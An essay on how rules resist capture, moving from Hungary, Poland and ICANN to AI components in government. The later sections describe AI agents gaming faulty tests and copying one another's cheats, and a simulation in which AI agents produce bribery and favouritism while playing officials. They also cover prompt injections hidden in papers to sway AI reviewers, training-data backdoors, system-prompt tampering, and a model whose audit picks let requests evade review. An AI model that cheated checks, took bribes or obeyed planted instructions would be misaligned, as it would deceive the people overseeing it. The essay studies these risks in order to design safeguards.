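In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled, by seven judges to six, that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its essential features, or "basic structure", a term the constitution doesn't mention. Two years later Indira Gandhi's government passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election, and the court struck that part down. In 2015 it also struck down an amendment that would have given the law minister and two outside members a say in choosing judges. The court may have been defending its independence, its control over appointments, or both.

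Some constitutions protect a clause but not the rule that protects it. If changing clause A takes four-fifths of parliament, but two-thirds can change that requirement, a two-thirds majority can lower the threshold and then change the clause. South Africa closes this gap for its founding values. Changing them takes 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, and so does changing the clause that sets this threshold. Changing most other provisions takes two-thirds of the Assembly.

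In what the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau call tiered design, some parts of a constitution are harder to amend than others. A single threshold would make every part equally easy or hard to change. Tiers can protect the rules that keep elections competitive and courts independent while leaving the rest flexible. Choosing what goes in the top tier is difficult because, as Landau had pointed out earlier, someone who can't alter a protected clause can often get the same result another way, such as by appointing friendlier judges.

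### Hungary's two-thirds majority

Unlike South Africa's constitution, Hungary's old constitution let a smaller majority repeal a supermajority rule. From 1995 it required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal that requirement. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats and repealed the requirement.

Fidesz had won 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into a two-thirds majority. According to the Electoral Reform Society, that system came from a compromise between the Communist Party and the opposition at the end of the Cold War. The Slovak Spectator's *Hungary's Fidesz party has 2/3 majority* (2010) reports that Fidesz won 263 of 386 seats, five more than it needed.

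| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% |

Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can adopt or amend a constitution, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *Voting*. Fidesz needed no referendum and no other party. It used its majority as follows:

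1. It changed the constitution ten times in half a year, as Kovács and Tóth report in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, and cut the powers of the Constitutional Court.
2. It removed the rules that had given opposition parties a real say in choosing the court's judges.
3. It adopted a new constitution in 2011 on its own votes.
4. It rewrote the electoral law and reduced parliament to 199 seats.
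5. It gave many of its appointees long terms, and greatly increased the number of subjects on which parliament could legislate only by a two-thirds majority.

In the first election under the new rules, Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 133 of the 199 seats, according to Szente (2014). That is the minimum for a two-thirds majority. The new electoral law may have given them that majority, although the opposition was also divided.

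The Constitutional Court resisted for a while. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) describes how parliament passed separate "transitional provisions" and declared them part of the constitution, which would have prevented the court from reviewing them. In 2012 the court rejected that claim and annulled some of them. Fidesz then wrote many of the provisions into the constitution itself, along with a rule that the court could check only whether an amendment had followed the correct procedure. In 2013 the court accepted this limit.

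Later, Fidesz could sometimes get what it wanted without an amendment. It lost its two-thirds majority in a 2015 by-election, and the next year it fell two votes short of amending the constitution to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity" against EU law. Within weeks the court, by then filled with judges Fidesz had chosen, developed a similar doctrine by interpreting the existing constitution.

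### Poland's court without an amendment

Poland's Law and Justice party never had enough votes to amend the constitution. In 2015 it won 51% of the seats in the lower house, the Sejm, where an amendment needs two-thirds. The Constitutional Tribunal could strike down laws the party passed, so the party set out to control it.

The outgoing parliament had given Law and Justice a pretext by electing five judges in October 2015, including two for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, swore in none of them. The new parliament elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in within days. The Tribunal ruled that three of the October judges had been validly elected, but Duda still didn't swear them in.

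A new law then required the Tribunal to hear most cases in order of arrival, with at least 13 of its 15 judges present. The Tribunal struck this law down, but the government refused to publish the ruling, and under Poland's constitution a ruling takes effect only when published. When the Tribunal president's term ended in December 2016, Duda appointed a successor acceptable to the government.

These steps required only a simple majority, a cooperative president and a government willing to ignore court rulings. The amendment rule remained intact, but it protected only the constitution's text. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Tribunal panel that included one of the disputed judges was not a lawful court.

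### When safeguards protect the captor's appointees

Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023. The coalition that replaced it had 248 of the Sejm's 460 seats, but overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone votes. In 2024 parliament passed laws to reform the Tribunal and the council that nominates judges. Instead of signing them, President Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review, which left the disputed Tribunal to rule on its own reform. The next president, Karol Nawrocki, was elected in 2025 with Law and Justice's support. Meanwhile, the new government had stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, a tactic its members had condemned when Law and Justice used it.

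Hungary's opposition had more power to act because Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in April 2026. With only 120 seats, it could have governed, but Fidesz's rules would have limited what it could change. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts around 35 areas, including family policy and taxation, that required a two-thirds majority. A Budget Council with Fidesz appointees could veto the budget, and if parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president, whom Fidesz's majority had also chosen, could dissolve it.

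After Fidesz lost, these rules protected the people it had put in place, even though each one resembles an ordinary safeguard. Long terms can shield officials from political pressure, and a budget veto can stop reckless spending.

Tisza passed two constitutional amendments in its first months. The first, as OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) explains, limited prime ministers to eight years and counted earlier terms, which barred Orbán from returning. The second passed in July by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Its main effects were to:

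- end President Tamás Sulyok's term immediately;
- set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the 15;
- restore the court's power to review tax and budget laws and let its judges elect their own president;
- reduce the number of subjects that needed a two-thirds majority and abolish the Budget Council's veto;
- bar anyone who had served 12 years in parliament from standing again.

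Sulyok stepped down after approving the amendment. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he'd had no choice.

The constitution already allowed parliament to impeach a president, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the process. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) still objected that the government had provided no due process and had given the public five days to comment. It compared the new retirement age to Fidesz's 2011 decision to make judges retire at 62, which the EU's top court found unlawful.

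Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the human rights group Hungarian Helsinki Committee, take a middle position in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*. They accept that officials who helped erode the rule of law may have to go, but they want a clear justification, broad consultation and an independent way of choosing successors. They would have ended the term of every constitutional judge whom one party had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement. This would have removed more judges than the age limit did, but for a reason connected with the problem.

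The limit on parliamentary service is harder to defend. It does nothing to repair the courts, and Gizińska reports that it will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing at the next election. Tisza is a new party, so it will lose far fewer.

In August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to both amendments because a limit that Fidesz had introduced in 2013 prevented it from reviewing their content. Verfassungsblog notes that the dissenting judges revived arguments the court had used against Fidesz in 2012. A court that can check only procedure has to treat an amendment that entrenches a party the same way as one that removes the party's appointees.

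### How ICANN planned for capture

ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, explicitly designed its rules to guard against capture. A contract had long given the US government some influence over ICANN. When the government decided to let the contract end in 2016, people involved in running the internet asked who would restrain ICANN's board.

A working group proposed a new body, the Empowered Community, with five members. They represent regional internet address registries, managers of country domains such as .fr, groups concerned with general domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. Its main powers have these thresholds:

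| Decision | Members that must support it | Objections that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 | 2 |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 | 2 |
| Start a binding independent review | 3 | 2 |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 | 2 |
| Recall the whole board | 4 | 2 |

ICANN's board can change an ordinary bylaw unless the Community rejects the change. Changing a fundamental bylaw requires approval from the Community and from three-quarters of the directors. The fundamental bylaws cover ICANN's mission, the Community's powers and the procedure for changing fundamental bylaws, so nobody can use the two-step method that worked in Hungary.

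The design resists takeover better than obstruction. A captor would need 12 of the 16 voting directors and at least three of the five Community members to force through a harmful fundamental change, but only two Community members to block a change or save a bad board. If each Community member independently had a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least three would be captured is about 0.9%, and the chance that at least two would be is about 8%.

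The working group checked its plan with more than 30 "stress tests". For each, it described a possible crisis and compared what the community could do under the old and new rules. In one scenario, a group of stakeholders captured ICANN. In another, someone paralysed ICANN by using the new accountability procedures too heavily.

The most disputed test concerned the governments' committee, which traditionally gave ICANN advice by consensus. If it switched to majority voting, a bloc of governments could use it to pressure the board. The working group responded by reserving the strongest protection for advice to which no government formally objected. The board needs a 60% vote to reject such advice. If the board carries out the committee's consensus advice, the committee also can't vote in the Community on a challenge to that decision.

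These tests helped find a specific weakness before anyone had exploited it. But they covered only crises the designers had imagined, and they showed whether a remedy existed, not whether people would agree to use it. The Community first used its approval power in 2017, on a routine change to the board committee that handled complaints, which is weak evidence of how it would cope with a determined attempt at capture.

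### Can a rule resist seizure and still allow repair?

Hungary shows both sides of the dilemma. Fidesz could seize the state because one election gave it the power to rewrite the constitution. It then made some rules hard to change, and those rules protected its appointees. Tisza could remove those appointees only because the electoral system had exaggerated its victory, as it had Fidesz's. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that Tisza's result was almost a mirror image of Fidesz's in 2022.

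One solution would be to count votes instead of seats, so that an amendment needs the support of parties that together won two-thirds of the vote. Neither Fidesz in 2010 nor Tisza in 2026 could then have passed an amendment alone. But Fidesz won 38% in 2026, so it could have blocked the repair.

A delay that spans an election, as Sweden requires, gives voters a chance to stop an amendment. Under that rule, Fidesz would have had to wait until 2014 to confirm its constitution. But it could still have rewritten the electoral law, a separate statute, before the election and then confirmed the constitution with its 133 seats. So the delay would also have to cover the electoral law and the rules for appointing judges. It would also have slowed Tisza's repairs, since the party would have had to wait until after the next election, due in 2030, to remove a president whose term ended in 2029.

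Expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants to keep a rule. In Canada a legislature can override certain constitutional rights, but each override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and by then there must have been an election. Hungary could similarly have made its two-thirds requirements for subjects such as taxation lapse a year after every election unless two-thirds of the new parliament renewed them. Fidesz could have kept its requirements in force until 2026, but even a government with a simple majority could then have let them lapse.

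The same expiry date would be dangerous for a real safeguard, such as judicial independence, because just over a third of parliament could end it by refusing to renew it. A safeguard can also lapse by accident, as happened when Compound's emergency veto expired before members had voted to extend it. Expiry dates work better for special powers and policy restrictions than for the basic rules of elections and courts.

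Scheduled reviews prompt a decision about the rules but don't remove any automatically. Fourteen US states ask their voters at fixed intervals, usually every 20 years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. This lets voters bypass legislators who benefit from the existing rules. But a convention can also be captured, and voters often prefer not to risk one. In New York in 2017, about five in six voters who answered the question voted no.

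Temporary repairs could combine some of these ideas. A new government with enough seats could replace captured office-holders at once, but the changes would lapse after the next election unless a broader majority confirmed them. Tisza's amendment does this in part, because the new president will serve only until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most. The 12-year limit on parliamentary service does not expire. A captor could still call its own purge a repair, but this approach would limit how long the purge lasted without wider support.

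Hungary is now planning a permanent replacement for its constitution. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) describes a draft law, open for comment until 15 January 2027, that would create a 40-member body to help the government prepare the new text. The governing party would nominate ten members and opposition groups in parliament six. Parties outside parliament, civil society groups, legal institutions and academics would nominate the rest. Magyar expects the process to take about a year and end in a referendum. On 11–12 December, the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, is due to consider questions about the new constitution and Sulyok's removal (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

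The proposed body would be much more diverse than the majority that wrote the 2011 constitution, but it would only advise. Fazekas and colleagues note that Tisza's two-thirds majority could still adopt a new constitution alone. Parliament could reduce that risk by first amending the constitution to require a referendum both to replace it and to repeal the referendum requirement itself.

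## How can AI components be captured, or misuse authority themselves?

An AI component is an AI system with a role in a group's governance protocol. Its rules can be far easier to rewrite than Hungary's constitution, which the governing parties needed two-thirds of parliament to change. If a city uses a language model to screen bids for contracts, anyone who can edit the model's written instructions can change how the city treats bidders, without a vote and perhaps without a public record.

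Someone who wants to capture an AI component has to influence the people who run it or the material it reads, because the model itself has no use for bribes such as cash or a later job. The component can also break its rules when nobody is trying to capture it.

### What power does each role carry?

| Role | What the AI component does | Power it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Condenses hearings, comments or evidence | Determines what readers never see |
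| Adviser | Recommends an option | Sets the choice that busy people will accept |
| Delegate | Votes on someone's behalf | One vote per person, or a bloc if many people use the same model |
| Decision-maker | Awards a contract or refuses a permit | The decision itself, until someone overturns it |
| Monitor | Looks for violations | Directs investigators toward some cases and away from others |
| Enforcer | Releases a payment or freezes an account | Immediate effect, perhaps before anyone can object |

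Formal rank is a poor guide to this power. Suppose a council receives 3,000 comments on a quarry and reads only a two-page summary. Councillors can ask for the reasons behind a recommendation they find odd, but they won't know to ask about an objection that the summary left out.

One component can also hold several roles. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes an Albanian plan for 83 AI assistants, each serving one member of parliament. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses during debates. A slant in the assistants' shared software would reach all 83 members at once, whereas a lobbyist has to win them over one at a time.

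AI delegates that vote on people's behalf make votes easier to buy. Suppose 1,000 people vote on how to spend a common fund, and 300 of them use delegates built on the same model. If the other 700 split evenly, whoever controls the model decides the result. In the economists' models of vote-buying, a buyer must make each voter an offer, but here the buyer needs to bribe only the engineer who maintains the software.

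### Where can someone take control?

A language model's operator adds instructions, often called the system prompt, to every conversation, so a single edit affects every user. The best-known cases of tampering involve Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly left out sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the instructions again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age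 of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of the replies.

xAI said that whoever made the May change had circumvented its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised further checks and began publishing Grok's instructions.

Neither change lasted long enough to count as capture, and Grok was not making decisions for anyone. But it would be more worrying if a captor copied the February change than the May one. Absurd replies made the May change obvious, whereas an answer with a few sources missing looks normal.

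*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and that users complained of a political tilt. An internal review can stop a rogue employee, but not a change that the company's leaders want. Publishing the instructions at least lets outsiders debate the actual wording.

People who can't change an AI component's instructions can try to add their own through the documents it assesses. A language model receives both as text, and it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers, by authors from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. One author defended this as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. The papers are evidence that some authors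 thought the trick was worth trying, but not that it got any of them a better review. A company bidding for a contract could hide similar instructions in its bid.

An attacker can also capture a model through its training data, though more slowly. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model respond to a hidden trigger. Larger models did not require more documents, up to the largest tested (13 billion parameters). The trigger only made the model produce nonsense, and a lasting bias toward one company might be much harder to plant.

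The supplier can also replace the model while keeping its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. No one had captured the model, and OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. A city that had tested the earlier version would have been taking advice from a version it had never tested.

Whoever can switch off an AI component holds a kind of veto over it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Even if the decision was right, a company made it, and the same power could serve worse ends. Someone who wants to disable an AI monitor may need to interrupt it only briefly. Customs staff in Madagascar got around a random draw with similarly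 short interruptions.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as a government minister. It had started that January as a chatbot on the state's online portal. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

Three months later, a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed and oversees Diella. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors have charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in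 assets. As of August 2026, the investigation was continuing and no one had been indicted.

The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and the allegations don't include tampering with the system. The case matters because AKSHI, the agency that oversees Diella, also manages public databases, state IT systems and procurement processes.

Under the government's plan, Diella will collect bidders' data directly from more than 40 public registries. *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, from Albania's Media and Information Agency, presents this as a way to stop officials from manipulating companies' documents. It would probably make that fraud harder, but it would also make the registries more valuable to a captor. Someone who could alter a company's tax record wouldn't need to tamper with Diella. The agency that oversees the AI also manages public databases.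 Diella's technology comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to anticor.world (2025), which gives foreign suppliers some control too.

It is still unclear what Diella decides. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert whom Shehu interviewed, saw no public evidence that it makes decisions autonomously. Rama has said that the government is not delegating final decisions to it. *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, published by 24 Orë in November 2026, reported that Rama was still describing procurement run entirely by AI as an aim.

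A human who makes the final decision adds protection only if they look beyond the AI's recommendation. Otherwise the AI component in effect chooses the winner, and the official can blame the software. Albania's opposition raised this problem when it asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, according to Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption*. Rama has promised that every step will be traceable, but a record would help investigators only if the people under investigation couldn't edit it.

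### Can several models check one another?

An institution that distrusts one model might ask two or three and compare their answers. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. A check that flags disagreement between two models would therefore have missed most of the questions that both got wrong on the second leaderboard.

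Random choice is an undemanding comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two human experts might also match more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues found patterns that should worry anyone who wants independent checks:

- Models from the same company shared more errors.
- More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.
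- A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Checking a list of suppliers can therefore miss a common cause of failure. Buying the best model from each of three companies may also give less independence than the three brand names suggest.

Similar problems arise when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. The judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake. An AI monitor with this bias would be most lenient toward the errors it shared.

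Having several models vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time with independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

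Comparing voting with the best single model slightly understates the value of voting, since an institution may not know in advance which model is best. A second model also helps catch mistakes that only one of the two makes. But when models share weaknesses, the extra protection from each added model shrinks quickly, as with any common-cause failure.

These studies measured errors that nobody had deliberately caused. They didn't test whether a document designed to mislead one model would mislead the others, or whether someone who captured one supplier could influence another. Shared errors make it plausible that one document could mislead several models. Whether influence could spread between suppliers depends more on who owns, funds and maintains the models.

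### AI agents in government roles

An AI component might also abuse its position without being captured. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, looked for this in simulated governments where AI agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. Each agent had goals and powers, and a separate program relayed messages and determined what happened next.

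The researchers tested six models under three structures. The "communist" structure concentrated executive authority. The "socialist" structure had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a planning commission. The "us_federal" structure separated the executive, legislature and courts, and added an audit office. An AI judge then searched 28,112 transcript segments for abuses such as bribery, favouritism and blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment crossed the judge's threshold.

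The table gives the share of runs that failed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. GPT-5 mini had 8 runs under the communist structure, 10 under the socialist and 12 under the federal. Every other model had 10 runs under each structure.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% (47.3–99.7) | 30% (6.7–65.2) | 75% (42.8–94.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (12.2–73.8) | 10% (0.3–44.5) | 80% (44.4–97.5) |
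| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% (69.2–100) | 70% (34.8–93.3) | 90% (55.5–99.7) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) | 90% (55.5–99.7) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly every time. They credit distributed authority and collective oversight for the socialist structure's results.

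The differences between structures are probably not all due to chance. If GPT-5 mini had the same failure rate under the communist and socialist structures, a gap this large would appear only about once in 40 attempts. But the explanation doesn't fit the federal results. The federal structure divided authority most explicitly, yet GPT-5 mini failed there almost as often as under the centralised one, and Claude failed twice as often.

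Apart from who held power, the structures also differed in their economies, missions and numbers of agents, any of which could have affected the results. For example, the federal version had 28 agents and the communist one had 21. More agents may produce more text, which gives the judge more chances to find a failure.

The figures do not show that structure matters more than the model. Under the socialist structure, failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 100% for three of the Qwen models, and no single model varied that much between structures. Excluding the models that always failed removes much of the evidence that the choice of model matters. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that those models were capable enough to overwhelm the structure, but the more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed less often.

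The scoring is also uncertain. When people checked 200 segments, they disagreed with 18% of the judge's findings of corruption, and the judge missed 26% of the cases they found. Vedanta and Kumaraguru therefore regard their rates as slightly too low. That may hold for single segments, but one false alarm fails a whole run. Runs average about 156 segments. If each run had that many and the judge wrongly failed 0.5% of innocent segments, more than half of innocent runs would fail.

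Some of the findings may not concern the agents' own conduct. One of the paper's examples of bribery describes fuel smugglers paying transport officers. An agent that reported such a crime in the simulated country could presumably have triggered the same alarm as one that took a bribe.

The paper reports that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but according to its own table, none of the tests that switch individual features on or off were run. The simulation is good evidence that some models produce accounts of corruption when they play government officials, but it gives little guidance on how to divide authority among models.

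### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a stronger set of experiments on how agents influence one another, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code to fit the faulty test and make it pass.

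When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents had no outside reward and were not told to cheat. An automatic check had accepted one violation, and this appeared to work as permission.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may have kept cheating partly because the record still showed them a method that worked, however it was labelled.

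Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted.

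The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not carry over to benefit claims or building permits. Cheating also didn't always persist, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem.

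The important result for a governance protocol is that agents who read one another's work are not independent. An agency might have 20 AI agents assess permit applications and store their decisions in a shared file. If a captor got one improper permit approved, the agents might treat it as a precedent and approve others without the captor having to pay for them. Vaid didn't test agents that served an outside interest, but the cheating spread regardless of why the first agent cheated.

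### Can AI make capture harder?

The same experiments also gave some encouraging results for the use of AI monitors. The reviewer caught almost every cheat, and one model reported the problem every time, even when shown a cheat that had been accepted. The faulty tests made cheating unusually easy to recognise, but many real violations also leave clear traces in records, such as the suspicious pairings in Madagascar's customs data.

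In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) trained a program to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. Using a simulation on past data, they estimated that audits targeted by the program would find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of audits assigned by lottery. However, mayors might learn which budget entries attract auditors and change them to avoid an audit, which would not work against a fair lottery.

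Governments already use such tools. Brazil's federal comptroller offers states and municipalities ALICE, a program that flags suspicious tenders, and China has begun using AI to look for corruption in public bidding. Vedanta and Kumaraguru cite both as early cases of AI in public administration. The evidence on Diella is mixed. Charter97 (2026) reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with Semanaj's view that there was no public evidence of Diella making decisions on its own.

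AI could also make regulators and legislators less dependent on industry for technical knowledge. With a model that can explain a long engineering report in minutes, a small office or a citizens' panel has some of the help that only well-funded groups could once afford. The panel could ask the model for the best objections to a company's figures before hearing from the company's experts.

This argument is reasonable, but it rests mostly on what the models can do rather than on measured changes in who wins policy disputes. The advice may also favour whoever controls the model. This conflict of interest is strongest when a legislator asks a commercial chatbot about AI regulation, because the chatbot is a product of the industry in question.

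The benefits are easiest to keep when the AI component only points people to cases worth examining. Someone who corrupts such a monitor can hide a rigged tender from it, but a losing bidder can still appeal and a prosecutor can investigate. Those human checks need protection too. According to IntelliNews, Albanian prosecutors suspect that kidnappers threatened a technology entrepreneur with death in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

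## How can these safeguards be specified for a system with AI components?

If a city tells its staff to "supervise the AI appropriately", nobody can ever show that they broke the rule. A usable specification answers seven questions about each AI component and each check on it:

- What may it do, and what must it never do?
- Who can change it, overrule it, replace it or switch it off?
- What event triggers each duty or power?
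- How soon must people act, and when does their power end?
- What can an outsider read, and when?
- How will anyone find out whether the rule works?
- What happens if the component or the check fails?

In an imaginary city, a board of 15 residents, drawn by lot, awards grants to repair run-down housing. It decides 600 applications a year, 60 of them from one large landlord. The files are long, so an AI summariser condenses each file to two pages under fixed headings. The summariser must not score applicants, recommend a decision or write to anyone.

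In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) write rules for AI agents in a similar form, using a grammar based on a 1995 paper by Crawford and Ostrom. Each rule has a subject, a "must", "may" or "must not", an action, the thing acted on, a condition and an "or else". The "or else" is easy to forget. In the housing example, it could be that a supplier who changes its model without notice gets no cases for three months.

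*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier, for the public record, on every AI system they use in an official action. It would cover the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, which would be a lot for courts and legislators to keep track of without dossiers.

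### Translating the safeguards

Selection by lot carries over well to a system with AI components if something other than the AI makes the draw. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested four models by asking them to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to a human reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose 17 of 1,008 new requests, a plausible number, but it chose them by identification number. All 17 were among the 18 requests whose numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who could influence those numbers could avoid review, and the audit rate would still look normal. In an earlier batch of the same size, the other three models picked between zero and four requests.

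When the researchers attached a random number to each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers required a review, so this is weak evidence about rare selections. The city can avoid the problem by having ordinary software select the cases from a publicly checkable draw. It should draw the supplier only once an application is complete, so that an applicant can't tailor it to a particular model, and draw the cases for rechecking only after the summary has arrived.

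Rotation is harder to apply to AI components. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests regularly changing model versions, the agents that work together and the systems that oversee them. But if only the model version changes, a briber's contact at the supplier is still there. The new version may also inherit its predecessor's instructions and stored notes. Rotation therefore has to move work between suppliers and delete what the old model stored.

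Punishing a model has a similar problem. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can alter a banned model by 1% and release it again under a new name. A ban should therefore apply to the company.

Dividing a judgement among several AI agents adds little if they are copies of one model. Ezaki and colleagues formed groups of four copies and asked each copy separately whether to take part in an activity. The goal was for a third of the group to take part. When all four saw the same identification number, they all made the same choice in 91% of groups with GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have matched in about 20% of groups. Telling the copies to choose at random and independently reduced the matching but didn't remove it. The task didn't involve weighing evidence, but three copies summarising the same application could easily overlook the same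 fact.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using different models with different instructions, hiding the agents' answers from one another until each has responded, and varying the order in which they contribute. These measures reduce copying between agents, but they can't remove errors that different companies' models already share.

A human veto is weak if people approve by habit. An official who has seen 200 accurate summaries has little reason to read the next one closely, and the record will show a human decision whether or not they do. The city can measure this with secret tests like the ones in Rahman's restaurant example. Once a month, staff could remove an important fact from a summary and later publish how many of these omissions the board noticed. They would have to correct the summary before the vote, so that no applicant lost a grant because of a test.

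Competition authorities also offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016. Idowu and colleagues consider rewarding AI agents that report collusion, but warn that agents might file false reports or collude without representing what they are doing as collusion. Leniency probably suits suppliers and their employees better, because they know when someone has asked them to slant a summary.

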